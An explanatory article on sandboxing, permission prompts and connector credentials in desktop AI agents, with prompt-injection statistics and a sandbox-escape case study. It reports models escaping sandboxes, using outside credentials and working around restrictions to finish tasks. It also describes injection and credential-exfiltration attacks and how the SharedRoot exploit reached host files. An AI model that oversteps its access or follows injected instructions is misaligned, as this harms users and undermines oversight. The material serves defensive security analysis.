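# Session sandboxes and server-side connector authorization in desktop AI agents, and where the isolation can fail

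## What a desktop agent can reach, and why permission prompts are not enough

A desktop AI agent is a program on a personal computer that lets a language model do work for the user as well as answer questions. It reads and writes files, runs code, and acts in online accounts such as mail and document storage. Anthropic sells two such agents, Claude Code for programmers and Claude Cowork for general office work.

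The access that makes an agent useful also determines how much harm it can do. An agent is compromised when it acts against its user's interest because of hostile input, its own misbehaviour or an attack on its software. Its blast radius is the most damage it could do with the access it has. Makers try to limit the blast radius by running each session's code in an isolated environment, giving that environment only short-lived credentials, and keeping the longer-lived credentials for mail and other services on a server. An older safeguard is the permission prompt, a dialog in which the user approves or refuses an action before the agent takes it.

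### One task from start to finish

Suppose a user keeps supplier invoices in a local folder and asks the agent to compare them with the suppliers' messages in a mailbox and report which invoices match, which amounts differ, and which invoices never arrived.

The user's request goes to the agent loop, the program that connects the model to the software that performs its actions. The model only produces text, so it cannot open a file itself, but it can write a structured request to open one. The loop passes that request to the software, adds the result to the conversation, and sends the whole conversation back to the model for the next step. A single job may take dozens of these rounds.

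The model's first request is to read the invoices. In Cowork, the user selects a workspace folder, which then appears inside the session sandbox, the isolated environment where one session's code runs. A folder or disk on the user's computer that appears inside the sandbox is called a mount. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering article from May 2026, lists three kinds of access to a mount: read-only, read-write, and read-write without deletion. Read-only access would be enough for the reconciliation until the agent has to save its results.

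There may be forty invoices, so the model writes a short program to extract and compare their totals. Nobody has reviewed this program, and its content depends partly on documents that strangers wrote. Cowork runs it in a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software with its own operating system. The user's real computer and its operating system are the host, and the virtual machine is the guest. Software called a hypervisor creates the guest and keeps it separate from the host. Each has its own kernel, the core of an operating system, which controls memory, files and devices. Code that gains root, the administrator account, in the guest therefore doesn't automatically gain any authority on the host. A container is a lighter form of isolation, in which separated groups of processes usually share one kernel. The sandbox may also have an egress allowlist, which lists the network destinations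 its code may contact.

The agent next needs to read the user's mail, which it does through a connector, a link that lets it read from or act in an outside service. Many connectors are MCP servers, programs that offer tools to an agent through a common format called the Model Context Protocol. These servers can run on the user's device (local) or elsewhere on the network (remote). When the user first connected the mailbox, the mail provider asked for consent and issued two tokens under OAuth, a standard for giving a program limited access to an account without sharing the password. The access token is sent with each request and soon expires. The refresh token lasts longer and is used to get new access tokens, so anyone who steals it and can use it may keep reading the mail until it expires or is revoked. This longer-lived authorization is called the connector credential. It is separate from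 the session token, a temporary credential that covers a single session and limits what the agent can do in it.

The connector returns the suppliers' messages, the loop adds them to the conversation, and the model writes a spreadsheet of mismatches. The conversation now holds text from a dozen outside companies, and the agent can read the whole mailbox and perhaps send from it. That combination allows prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in content the agent reads and the model follows them as if they came from the user. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, a safety document published with those models in September 2026, describes a nearly identical case in which hidden text in an email tells the agent to forward a month of internal messages, and the agent does so when the user asks for a summary of the inbox. The attacker needs no password and no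 flaw in the mail software. The agent has become a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

### Three sources of risk

In its May article, Anthropic sorts the risks by where the harmful action originates: the user, the model or an external attacker. User misuse can be malicious or careless, such as asking the agent to bypass an irritating check or to run a destructive command the user does not understand. Model misbehaviour is a harmful action that no one asked for. External attackers use prompt injection or conventional attacks on the software around the model.

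Training a model to refuse malicious requests prevents some misuse. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3% of malicious coding requests in 610 test runs without the finished product's extra safeguards. Newer models do not always refuse more. Claude Opus 5.5 is three weeks newer, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that it refused malicious requests less often than the other models in the comparison, again without production safeguards. Refusal also does little to prevent harm from carelessness. If a user asks the agent to clear out duplicate invoices and the originals are lost too, the model had no reason to refuse the request.

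An agent's misbehaviour often looks like trying too hard to finish its task. Anthropic's engineers have seen Claude models escape a sandbox to finish a task. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 2026) describes further cases, in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and worked around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee. Anthropic judged the real-world impact of the cases it had found to be minimal. In the invoice task, an agent that cannot find one invoice might similarly look for a saved password to the supplier's portal.

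The tendency seems to have weakened in recent models. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports an Anthropic test with more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Mythos 5.2, released in November, used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. Most of the scenarios could be solved only by escaping, so these rates do not describe ordinary office work. Mythos 5.2's output also more often included suspicions that it was being evaluated than earlier models' output did, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour outside the laboratory harder to predict.

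A boundary in the environment can block access without identifying which of these causes is at work, whereas a safeguard that judges intentions has to recognise each case separately. Anthropic gives the example of credentials. If they never enter the sandbox, no user, model on an unexpected path or attacker can extract them from it. Similarly, a careless command, an overly thorough search or a hidden instruction in an invoice cannot reach a payroll folder that the user never mounted.

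However, a boundary protects only what lies outside it. The reconciliation task needs access to the invoice folder and the mailbox, so a compromised agent can corrupt the invoices or misuse the mail without crossing the boundary. Anthropic acknowledges this limit when it says it designed Cowork so that the workspace folder is the only thing a compromised Claude can damage "until the user adds connectors". A person or another system still has to watch what the agent does with everything the task requires.

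### Asking the user

The user is the obvious choice to approve an agent's actions. At launch, Claude Code could read freely but had to ask before it wrote a file, ran a command or used the network. Anthropic reasoned that programmers could judge these requests because they read shell commands every day.

Within weeks, Anthropic saw signs of approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention as they answer the same kind of question repeatedly. Users approved about 93% of permission prompts, according to the company's own telemetry, and the other figures in this account also come from Anthropic. The approval rate is weaker evidence of fatigue than it first appears, because most of what a coding agent asks to do is harmless. If 5 prompts in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfectly attentive user would approve 99.5% of all prompts, a higher rate than Anthropic recorded. The rate alone doesn't show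 how many approved actions should have been refused or how long users looked at them.

The evidence for fatigue comes more from how people changed with practice. Experienced users auto-approved roughly twice as often as new ones, but they also interrupted the agent more often. Anthropic reads this as a shift from checking every step to stepping in when something looks wrong. That may well be a sensible way to supervise, but it requires someone who can notice when the agent goes wrong, which gets harder as its commands grow longer or several agents run at once. Stepping in also comes too late for an action that takes one second and can't be undone, such as sending a file to a stranger.

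Anthropic then put an operating-system sandbox around Claude Code. Inside it, the agent could read, write within its workspace and run largely without interruption, while the network stayed closed by default. Permission prompts fell by 84%, which shows that most of the earlier prompts concerned actions Anthropic was willing to allow within a boundary. The figure does not measure whether harm also fell. Users may read the remaining prompts more carefully or click through them as before, and Anthropic gives no approval rate for the period after the change.

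Another remedy is to automate the approvals. Claude Code's auto mode uses a classifier, a model trained to sort inputs into categories, to decide which commands may proceed. According to Anthropic, it blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and misses about 17% of "overeager" actions, where the agent does more than the user wanted. The chance of at least one miss grows over a long job. If a session contained five overeager actions and the misses were independent, that chance would be about 61%. In practice misses probably cluster, because a classifier that overlooks one kind of action will tend to overlook it again.

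The 17% figure also doesn't measure how well auto mode works against an adversary. An attacker may disguise a request as routine to get past the classifier, which an overeager agent doesn't try to do. Anthropic describes auto mode as one layer inside a sandbox, not a substitute for one. It had still become the default permission mode in Claude Code by September 2026, which suggests that Anthropic trusts it more than it trusts a tired user to review permission prompts.

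Permission prompts also cannot protect against anything that happens before they appear. Three of the flaws reported to Anthropic between mid-2025 and January 2026 let code run in Claude Code before the user had consented to anything.

Cowork has a more basic problem than fatigue because its typical user is an office worker, who may not know how to judge code. A prompt about the invoice program would ask an accountant whether a page of unfamiliar code looks safe. Anthropic decided that it could not expect such users to judge shell commands, and that their boundary should be absolute and always on. None of the telemetry above comes from Cowork users, so we don't know how they answer prompts, but they probably do no better than programmers.

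Independent checks on these numbers are scarce. In *How we contain Claude across products*, a blog note with the same title as the article it discusses, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) complained that makers rarely document their sandboxes well enough for anyone to know how far to trust them, and praised Anthropic for doing so. Such documentation lets outsiders examine a design, but they cannot recompute an approval rate because only the company holds the telemetry.

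### When the user delivers the attack

Permission prompts can fail even without approval fatigue, because an attentive user may not recognize a malicious request. In an exercise that Anthropic ran on itself in February 2026, a researcher sent an employee an ordinary-looking email with a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt read like routine task instructions, but its setup steps included reading the file that holds the user's cloud credentials, encoding the contents and sending them to an outside address. The employee ran it. Anthropic reports that when the team ran the same prompt 25 times, Claude sent out the credentials in 24 of them.

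The 24 successes in 25 runs measure how reliably one prompt worked. If the runs are treated as a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for that prompt's success rate is about 80% to 99.9%. The result doesn't estimate how often phishing prompts succeed in general, because the researcher wrote only this one and the runs were counted after the exercise had already succeeded. Anthropic does not report how many employees received the email, which model was running or what other safeguards were on. The exercise also used Claude Code, whereas in Cowork the credentials file would normally be outside the mounted folder.

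Still, the mechanism does not depend on the numbers. Model-level defences try to detect instructions in other text that conflict with what the user wants. Here the instruction came from the user, so there was no conflict to detect. Anthropic adds that a human contractor with the same script would have done the same thing, and concludes that only the environment could have helped, through a file boundary that keeps the credentials out of reach or a network control that blocks the transfer whoever requested it.

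That conclusion goes somewhat further than the exercise. A classifier could in principle block any transfer of credentials to an unknown address, regardless of who asked for it, and Anthropic reports no comparison run with such a check in place. But such a classifier would itself be acting as a boundary, and it would miss some cases. The invoice user could be tricked in the same way. A message from a supposed colleague might offer a prompt for month-end reconciliation that includes an extra step to copy the mailbox somewhere else. The user would approve that step along with the rest because they had pasted in the prompt themselves.

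### How often prompt injection succeeds

Models have become much better at ignoring instructions hidden in what they read. The success rates need care, though, because a single attempt and a series of attempts give very different pictures. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, built a benchmark from attacks that people had submitted in public competitions. It has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, chosen because they worked across several models. Anthropic published these results for it in September 2026, as the probability that an attacker succeeds at least once within the given number of attempts:

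| Model | 1 attempt | Within 10 attempts | Within 15 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, was at 9.2% within 15 attempts, and most others were between 24% and 53%. The comparison is not quite even, because Gray Swan tested the Claude models without safeguards specific to prompt injection but tested the others through their public services, which may have had such safeguards.

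The success of attacks also depends on the kind of work. Within 15 attempts, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 4.1% of cases when the model operated a graphical interface by looking at the screen, in 0.3% when it wrote code, and in 0.0% when it called tools. The invoice task uses a mail connector and a generated program, so it falls into the two safer categories. The choice of model matters as well. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model from October, resists such attacks less well than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on a Gray Swan benchmark. Anthropic claims that Opus 5.5 does as well as or better than Opus 5 on every injection test in its card.

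A benchmark of known attacks becomes outdated. In July, *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) cited an attack success rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts for Opus 5 on an earlier edition. About a month later, the rate for the same model was 4.8%. Anthropic had meanwhile added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its report, and the results had begun to include answers from the older models that take over when a safety classifier blocks a request. Neither result suggests that Opus 5 itself had become weaker.

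Attackers who adapt do far better. Gray Swan also makes an automated attacker called Shade, which learns from the model's responses. A new version made 200 attempts against Fable 5.1 in each of 40 coding scenarios. It succeeded in 56.87% of attempts, and in 12.80% once Anthropic switched on its probes, which inspect tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them. Even with the probes on, Shade succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios. Anthropic calls the test highly permissive, which is reasonable because Shade had trained on the same scenarios it attacked, and a real attacker rarely gets 200 unnoticed tries at a known target.

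Fable 5.1 hands the older Claude Opus 4.8 requests that look like risky security work, and in the run without probes, every successful attack came through an answer from Opus 4.8. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. That result gives users little reassurance, because an agent resists injection only as well as the model reading the hostile text, and users do not choose which model that is.

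The most encouraging result comes from Anthropic's test of Cowork itself, which ran 110 browser scenarios with ten attempts at each. Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 2.64% of attempts with the safeguards off, a configuration that Cowork does not offer, and in none with auto mode on. But the attacks came from earlier work against Opus 4.7, and nobody had adapted them to the newer model or its safeguards. If the scenarios are treated as a random sample, zero successes in 110 is also consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2.7% of scenarios.

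Few people in the field expect the rate to reach zero in general. Schneier, in the same post that praises Opus 5, calls preventing prompt injection impossible in the general case, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that OpenAI has admitted the problem may never be fully solved. Even a small rate matters for email, because an attacker can send one message to any number of people at almost no cost. If the 0.1% rate for a single attempt carried over to real inboxes, an attacker who sent the same message to a thousand people whose agents read their mail could expect about one of those agents to obey. The actual number could be lower because of the probes, or higher if the attack were new.

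## What a session sandbox separates from what

Some hostile instructions will get past the model, and the damage then depends on where the agent's code runs and what it can reach from there. Makers use the word sandbox for very different arrangements. Four questions tell them apart:

- What separates the code from the host?
- What separates one session from another?
- What survives when the session ends?
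- Which of the agent's functions run outside the sandbox?

The last one is easy to overlook because a maker can truthfully say that its agent runs code in a sandbox even when the parts that read files and call other programs run on the host.

### Process sandboxes, gVisor containers and virtual machines

To open a file or send data, a program must make a request, called a system call, to a kernel, which carries it out. Kernels are large and have bugs, and an attacker who exploits a bug through a system call may gain control of everything that kernel manages. The strength of a sandbox therefore depends heavily on which kernel handles the system calls made inside it.

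A process sandbox runs code directly on the host and relies on the host's kernel to block certain requests. Claude Code uses this kind of sandbox, with Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. According to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, the operating system applies the rules to every shell command and any program the command starts. Linux sandboxes usually use namespaces, which limit what a process can see, and seccomp, which limits the system calls it can make. The code still runs on the shared kernel. *Let's discuss sandbox isolation* gives the example of a flaw in how a kernel reads network packets, which would affect every ordinary container on that machine.

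Two sessions in process sandboxes share the host's kernel and usually the same user account, so only the sandbox's rules keep them apart. Changes to the workspace persist because commands work directly on the host's files. Much of the agent also runs outside the sandbox. In Claude Code, the built-in file tools, the MCP servers and the hooks (commands that run automatically at certain points) run directly on the host, according to Anthropic's *Sandbox environments*. Running the whole program in a container or virtual machine would enclose them too.

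The defaults can also be permissive. Anthropic's *Security and data handling*, written for reviewers of Claude for Government, describes programming sessions in that edition's desktop app. By default, a sandboxed command can read any file the user's account can open but can write only to permitted folders and temporary locations. Users can exempt particular commands from the sandbox, and on Windows these sessions have no operating-system sandbox. With the default read access, the agent could still read the cloud credentials from Anthropic's phishing exercise, and only the network rules would stop it from sending them out.

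gVisor is a kernel that runs as an ordinary program. Code in a gVisor container makes its system calls to gVisor, which handles them itself and makes only a small set of calls to the host kernel. gVisor's developers add seccomp and namespaces as a second layer around their own program. An attacker would normally have to break gVisor first and then get through the host kernel using the few calls that remain. Anthropic runs the code that its chat product, claude.ai, generates in gVisor containers on its own servers. Each session has a temporary filesystem, and none of the code runs on the user's computer.

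In a full virtual machine, the hypervisor uses the processor's hardware support to isolate the guest kernel from the host. An attacker who takes over the guest kernel still needs a flaw in the hypervisor or something useful that the host shares with the guest. The maker still has to answer the other three questions, which are whether each session gets a new virtual machine or shares one, whether the disk is kept or erased, and which side of the boundary the agent loop runs on. Cowork's design has changed on several of these points within a year.

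### The January 2026 design

Cowork's first version ran the whole agent, including the agent loop and the code it generated, in a guest virtual machine, which ran on the hypervisors that Apple and Microsoft supply with their operating systems. The user's credentials stayed in the host's keychain, its protected store for passwords.

Anthropic contrasts Cowork's first version with Claude Code, where a privileged process outside the sandbox decides whether to run each command inside it. A persuasive injected prompt or a tired user's click can get that process to run a command without the sandbox. That version of Cowork had no component with the authority to grant such an exception, so office workers got the always-on boundary Anthropic wanted for them.

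Outside analyses of the Mac version in early 2026 confirmed this outline. *Reversing Claude CoWork*, *A Review of Claude Cowork Virtualization* and the security company Pluto Security all describe a Linux guest in which Cowork ran the agent's work. But some functions ran outside the guest. Pluto Security found that the agent browsed the web through the user's own Chrome on the host, with the user's real cookies and logged-in accounts. Computer use, the feature that takes screenshots and moves the mouse, also ran on the host and still does. Harmonic Security's *Securing Claude Cowork* quotes Anthropic as saying that "Computer use has no sandbox between Claude and your applications."

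The outside analyses disagree about what survived a session. Pluto Security concluded from the logs that the guest formatted its session disk at every start, so nothing carried over. *A Review of Claude Cowork Virtualization* cites a log from 28 February in which the restarted guest mounted the session disk and recovered an earlier session's account from it. The app also let users resume earlier sessions, which requires some stored state. The analysts may have examined different versions, or the guest may have formatted only new disks. Users of the version in the 28 February log could not safely assume that a closed session had left nothing in the guest.

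### One virtual machine with several users in it

*Reversing Claude CoWork* traced what happened when a Cowork session started on the desktop and found that the app launched a new process in a virtual machine that was already running, rather than creating a separate virtual machine for each session. Each session got its own Linux user account with a random name, and ordinary file permissions stopped one account from reading another's files. *A Review of Claude Cowork Virtualization* adds that these accounts had no administrator rights, and calls the arrangement effective as long as no flaw inside the virtual machine lets a user gain them.

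An attacker with root in a virtual machine can reach the files of every user on it, but root there does not by itself give access to another virtual machine. Suppose one Cowork session is reconciling invoices while another works on a payroll folder, and a hostile invoice gives an attacker guest root. If each session has its own virtual machine, the attacker controls only the invoice session. If both sessions are users in the same virtual machine, the attacker can read and change the files of both. On a personal computer both sessions normally belong to the same person, so no stranger's data is at stake, but the user loses the separation between folders that they attached for different jobs.

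The shared arrangement still seems to be in place. Anthropic lists "per-session user isolation" among the protections inside the local virtual machine. It also says in its documentation for Claude Desktop on third-party model providers that the sandbox can stay running between sessions, so shell commands may be unable to reach a newly connected network drive until the next restart.

### Six mechanisms, two of them outside the guest kernel

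Anthropic counts six main isolation mechanisms in Cowork's virtual machine. Two work outside the guest kernel, so they would still hold if the agent gained guest root. The guest enforces the other four. Anthropic says it kept these minimal because the outer layers provide most of the isolation. The table reconstructs the six from Anthropic's administrator documentation and the outside analyses, and it may divide them differently from Anthropic's own diagram.

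| Mechanism | What it limits | Where it works |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hypervisor | Guest access to the host's memory, processes and devices | Outside the guest kernel |
| Proxy on the host with an egress allowlist | Which network destinations the guest can reach | Outside the guest kernel |
| System-call restrictions | What a session's programs can request from the guest kernel, such as direct network access | Inside |
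| A Linux user for each session | Access to other sessions' files | Inside |
| Bubblewrap | What a session's processes can see and do | Inside |
| Mounts for each session | Which of the shared host folders a session can see | Inside |

The hypervisor is certainly one of the two outer mechanisms, but the other is less certain. Pluto Security's analysis says the host enforces the allowlist, while Anthropic's comparison of its products lists vsock, a channel for messages between host and guest, alongside the hypervisor as a guard for the mounted workspace, so Anthropic may count this restricted channel as the second mechanism. The evidence that Cowork uses bubblewrap is also indirect, since *A Review of Claude Cowork Virtualization* inferred it from finding bubblewrap installed in the guest.

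Pluto Security's other findings fit Anthropic's description of thin inner layers. The service that manages sessions inside the guest ran as root with several standard Linux service protections switched off, and the guest's firewall had no rules. These settings matter less here than they would on an ordinary server, provided that the outer boundary holds and nothing valuable depends on the inner layers.

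The mounts determined which host folders a session could see, but guest root could bypass them. The Next Web's *Anthropic's Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials* reports that researchers at Accomplish AI later used a writable mount to read files across a Mac. Anthropic's statement that nothing else on the host was visible was therefore more accurate for an ordinary session user than for guest root.

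### Moving the agent loop onto the host

Anthropic moved the loop out of the virtual machine for reliability. When the whole agent ran in the guest, any startup failure made Cowork unusable, and the user could not ask Claude what had gone wrong. With the loop on the host, Claude can still respond and help fix the problem. File and web tools also keep working while the virtual machine is down, but shell commands return an error until it recovers.

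Local MCP servers also moved to the host, for other reasons. They were harder to audit inside the guest virtual machine, and updates to it could break the software they needed. Servers that had to connect to a local program, such as a database, had to run on the host in any case. Anthropic now treats local MCP servers like any other software a user might install and lets administrators decide which ones to allow.

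In June 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview* said that organizations that had joined during the research preview were still on the older design and would migrate later. Until they migrated, two customers could both be running Cowork on a desktop with the agent loop on different sides of the boundary.

Anthropic says that moving the loop had "minimal security impact" because the virtual machine still controls which files and network connections are available to code the agent executes. The claim is convincing for that code, since a program that the model writes to total invoices still runs behind the same hypervisor. Cowork also does not fall back to the host when the virtual machine fails. Anthropic says that in the government edition, Cowork always runs Claude's shell commands and code in the virtual machine. Linux programming sessions in the same app are weaker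 because their commands can run unprotected if the sandbox fails to start.

According to Anthropic, the part of the agent on the host also reads and writes files in connected folders and fetches web pages. A permission system in the desktop app now decides which files and sites these functions may reach, and the hypervisor does not limit the file tools. The documentation for third-party deployments says that on Windows the virtual machine does not mount USB sticks, so shell commands cannot reach a folder on one, but Claude's file tools can.

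Running file tools on the host instead of in the virtual machine can make a bug in the app more serious. Anthropic describes one such bug involving symbolic links, which are files that point to other locations. If software checks a path before following the link, a link inside an approved folder can lead to a file outside it. In the January design, a file tool with this bug would have run in the guest and could have reached only the files visible there. On the host, the same bug could expose anything the desktop app can open under the user's account. Anthropic's documentation says the app checks the final location, which addresses this particular error, but the virtual machine no longer backs up the app's checks.

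Anthropic reports that, across its products, hypervisors, seccomp and gVisor have been dependable, while the software it built around them has been the weak part. The permission system is part of that software. Anthropic has published no attack test that compares the two designs, so "minimal" is its engineers' judgment. That judgment seems fair for generated code but too generous for the agent as a whole. It also does not cover local MCP servers, which Anthropic moved in a separate change. According to the government edition's documentation, these servers run under the user's own account outside the virtual machine, so a compromised one could read the user's files without escaping a sandbox.

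### Sessions in the cloud

Cowork sessions now run on Anthropic's servers by default. Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud* describes this as more convenient because Claude can keep working when the computer is closed, and people can use Cowork from a browser or phone. The change also has substantial security effects.

Each cloud session gets its own sandbox, which Anthropic creates at the start and destroys at the end. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* states that no sandbox shares state with another session or organization. Guest root in the invoice session would therefore not give access to a payroll session, although it could on a desktop, where sessions share a virtual machine. The sandbox cannot reach private network addresses or Anthropic's internal systems, and its outgoing traffic must pass through an external proxy that code in the sandbox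 cannot reconfigure. Enterprise organizations start with no network access.

In the cloud design, the agent loop is back inside the sandbox with the code it generates. Code that took over the whole sandbox could probably interfere with the loop too, since Anthropic describes no further boundary between them. On the desktop, the hypervisor now separates the loop from the generated code. The cloud design keeps both off the user's computer and limits a takeover to one session. Anthropic does not name the isolation technology for cloud sessions, but gVisor is a reasonable guess, because claude.ai uses it and Pluto Security's *Inside Claude Managed Agents* found it in another of Anthropic's hosted agent products in April 2026. In that product, the agent's code ran as root by design, with gVisor as the boundary.

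Some of what a session produces remains after its sandbox is destroyed. Files that Claude delivers to the user stay in the user's account, while undelivered working files disappear. Claude's memory can also carry information from a task into later chats and from chats into tasks. Local sessions do not use that memory, so in this respect a cloud session can leave more behind than a local one, even after its sandbox is destroyed.

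Here too, some functions remain outside the sandbox. Connector calls happen elsewhere on Anthropic's servers, and a session can still reach folders and the browser on the user's device through the desktop app. Anthropic's *Use Cowork safely* states the consequence: "Isolation limits where Claude's code runs. It doesn't limit what Claude reads or does."

### Who can still run sessions locally

As of December 2026, what a session sandbox separates depends on the user's plan and on whether they have the "new Claude experience", which merges chat and Cowork.

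| Plan or edition | Local sessions |
| --- | --- |
| Pro and Max | Only tasks and scheduled tasks that began on the device before 6 October 2026 |
| Ultra | No local option in the new experience, which is rolling out to this plan |
| Team and Enterprise | Available in existing desktop deployments, unless the organization uses the new experience |
| Claude for Government | Code and shell commands in Cowork run in a local virtual machine |
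| Claude Desktop on third-party model providers | Sessions work on local files and run code in a local virtual machine |

Anthropic's pages are not quite consistent about whether Pro and Max subscribers can start new local tasks. The October version of the architecture overview contains the cutoff. The late November version of the cloud sessions page describes a switch for running new tasks locally that is unavailable only to people with the new experience, so Pro and Max subscribers still waiting for that experience might see it. The October rule is more specific, so it is safer for these subscribers not to rely on starting new local tasks.

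Team and Enterprise administrators can turn off cloud sessions for the whole organization and keep Cowork on the desktop. A session can't move between the cloud and the desktop, so a user who wants to switch has to start a new one.

### What security software can see

Companies often install endpoint detection and response (EDR) software on employees' computers to record what programs do and flag behavior that resembles an attack. EDR gets this information from the host's operating system. When an agent runs in a virtual machine, which protects the host if the agent is compromised, the guest kernel manages the agent's programs. The EDR on the host therefore records only a hypervisor process, and the security team can't use it to see the commands the agent runs.

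Defenders cannot easily get around this by installing a monitoring tool in the guest. *A Review of Claude Cowork Virtualization* describes an attempt in which the app detected the changed disk and rebuilt the virtual machine, and patching the checks did not help. This behavior makes it harder for an attacker to leave altered software in the guest, but it defeats the defender's software too. Cloud sessions run entirely outside the company's computers, so EDR cannot observe them either.

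Moving the agent loop and the local MCP servers to the host should have restored some visibility. Claude's own tools now change files from a host process, and local MCP servers run as ordinary host programs, so EDR can in principle record both. EDR still cannot tell whether an edit to an invoice came from the user's request or from an instruction hidden in an email, because that information is in the conversation.

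Companies depend on logs for that. In June 2026, Anthropic told administrators on a web page that Cowork activity did not appear in audit logs, data exports or the Compliance API, which organizations use to retrieve records of Claude use. Pluto Security had quoted the same limitation in March. By October, Anthropic had expanded and retitled the page, which now states that the Compliance API captures Cowork on the web, desktop and mobile. The product probably changed during the summer or early autumn. Reports from the middle of the year that call Cowork invisible to compliance systems were accurate then but are now outdated.

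Claude for Government is an exception to the newer rule, because there the Compliance API records sign-ins and configuration changes but never tool calls or conversations. Cowork logs prompts, responses, tool results and permission decisions locally, and the app does not send that log anywhere. An agency that wants central records can have the app export events through OpenTelemetry, a standard format for monitoring data. By default, the export includes each tool's name, the connector, the outcome, the duration and whether the user approved the call. An administrator must choose to include the content of prompts and results.

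Team and Enterprise administrators can also use OpenTelemetry. Anthropic acknowledges that its exports let them retrieve events afterwards but do not provide live monitoring. If the agent sends a supplier's contract to the wrong person, the records can help establish what happened, but only after the contract has been sent. The records also come from Anthropic's own software, whereas EDR would give the company an independent record.

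Local logs create a separate risk. In March, Pluto Security found complete transcripts on the Mac, including the contents of files the agent had read, in log files that any local program could open. When a user deleted a session, the logs of any additional agents that had handled parts of the task for Cowork stayed on the disk. Those logs would be useful to a company investigating an incident, but also to malware on the same computer.

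### How two other vendors draw the boundary

Docker's sandboxes for coding agents resemble Cowork's January design in that the whole agent runs inside a virtual machine. However, Docker's *Isolation layers* describes a separate virtual machine and kernel for each sandbox, so control of one guest does not extend to the others, whereas it could in Cowork's shared virtual machine. The agent can use administrator rights inside the guest. Docker says the hypervisor provides the isolation, not privileges within the guest, so the design does not rely on inner user accounts that root access in the guest would defeat.

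Docker's sandboxes, though, keep more than Cowork's cloud sandboxes do. Their disk survives restarts until the user deletes the sandbox, so a file planted by an attacker could still be there days later. Some agents also share a folder of skills (reusable instructions for particular kinds of work) with the host. A separate kernel does not protect anything the agent can change in a shared folder.

LangWatch takes nearly the opposite approach with Langy, an agent that runs on a server. Several Langy workers share one group of containers, with a single gVisor sandbox around them if the operator enables it. Each worker has its own Unix account and network proxy. LangWatch tells customers that the accounts separate neighbouring processes but do not fully isolate tenants, the customers who share a system. Cowork's desktop version used the same kind of separation between sessions. This is less risky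 on a desktop, where the sessions usually belong to one person, than on a shared server, where a neighbouring account may hold another company's data.

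## From root inside the virtual machine to the files of the host

Cowork's local virtual machine is supposed to keep a compromised agent away from the rest of the user's files. That protection rests on three premises:

1. The agent's code runs in the guest as an ordinary user without administrator rights.
2. That user cannot become guest root.
3. Guest root itself can reach only the host folders that the user connected.

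An attacker can reach the rest of the host's disk only if the last two premises are both false. If the attacker becomes guest root but the host shares only an invoice folder with the guest, the attacker gets only the invoices. If the host shares too much but the attacker remains an ordinary user, the guest's file permissions still block access to the extra files.

Researchers at Accomplish AI showed that both were false for Cowork on a Mac. They disclosed the attack, which they named SharedRoot, on 23 July 2026.

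### What Accomplish AI demonstrated

The Hacker News, a security news site, received the details before publication. Oren Yomtov, Accomplish AI's principal security researcher, told the site that his team connected a folder to a fresh Cowork session and sent one short message. The agent then read and wrote files all over the Mac without a permission prompt appearing. It could reach SSH keys, which let their holder log in to other computers, and credentials for cloud services.

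As designed, the agent's code first ran as a disposable user behind a system-call filter. It then exploited a known flaw in the guest's Linux kernel to become guest root. This gave it access to a read-write mount of the Mac's entire disk, which only guest root could see.

Guest root reached the Mac's files without breaking the hypervisor, because Cowork's own setup already shared the disk with the guest. The hypervisor still kept the guest out of the Mac's memory and processes, but a hypervisor does not determine which files the two sides share, so a stronger one would not have helped.

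Cowork's desktop app runs as the logged-in Mac user, and root inside the virtual machine could open host files only with that user's rights, not an administrator's. This limit gives most office workers little protection, because nearly everything they would mind losing is in files their own account can open.

SharedRoot was a demonstration, and neither The Hacker News nor The Next Web describes a victim or an attacker who used it. The researchers supplied the hostile instruction themselves, in the role of the user, so the test is weak evidence of how often a stranger's email could make Claude do the same. A real attacker would first have to overcome the model's resistance to prompt injection or get hostile code into the guest some other way. A malicious software package that the agent installs for an innocent reason would be enough, without any prompt injection.

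### The kernel flaw

The flaw is CVE-2026-46331 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, and its nickname is "pedit COW". COW stands for copy-on-write, a way of saving memory. Linux lets several programs share one copy of some data and makes a private copy only when one of them is about to change it.

The faulty code edits network packets. It calculated how much data to copy only once, before it started, although the position of each edit could shift later. Some edits could therefore land on memory that the kernel had not copied, according to *CVE-2026-46331* (2026), an entry in OSV's database of open-source vulnerabilities. That memory may hold the kernel's cached version of a file that the user is allowed to read but not change, and tampering with such files can give an ordinary user root. The fix makes the kernel recalculate the range to copy for each edit.

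Ordinary users cannot normally reach this code, because editing packets requires special network rights. Two settings in Cowork's guest removed that obstacle. The guest let any user create a user namespace, a private environment in which the user holds administrator-like rights that are supposed to apply only there. Its kernel also loaded the packet-editing module automatically on demand. User namespaces give an ordinary user the rights that the vulnerable code requires. Accomplish AI's chief technology officer, Or Hiltch, told The Hacker News that the namespaces are not the exploit.

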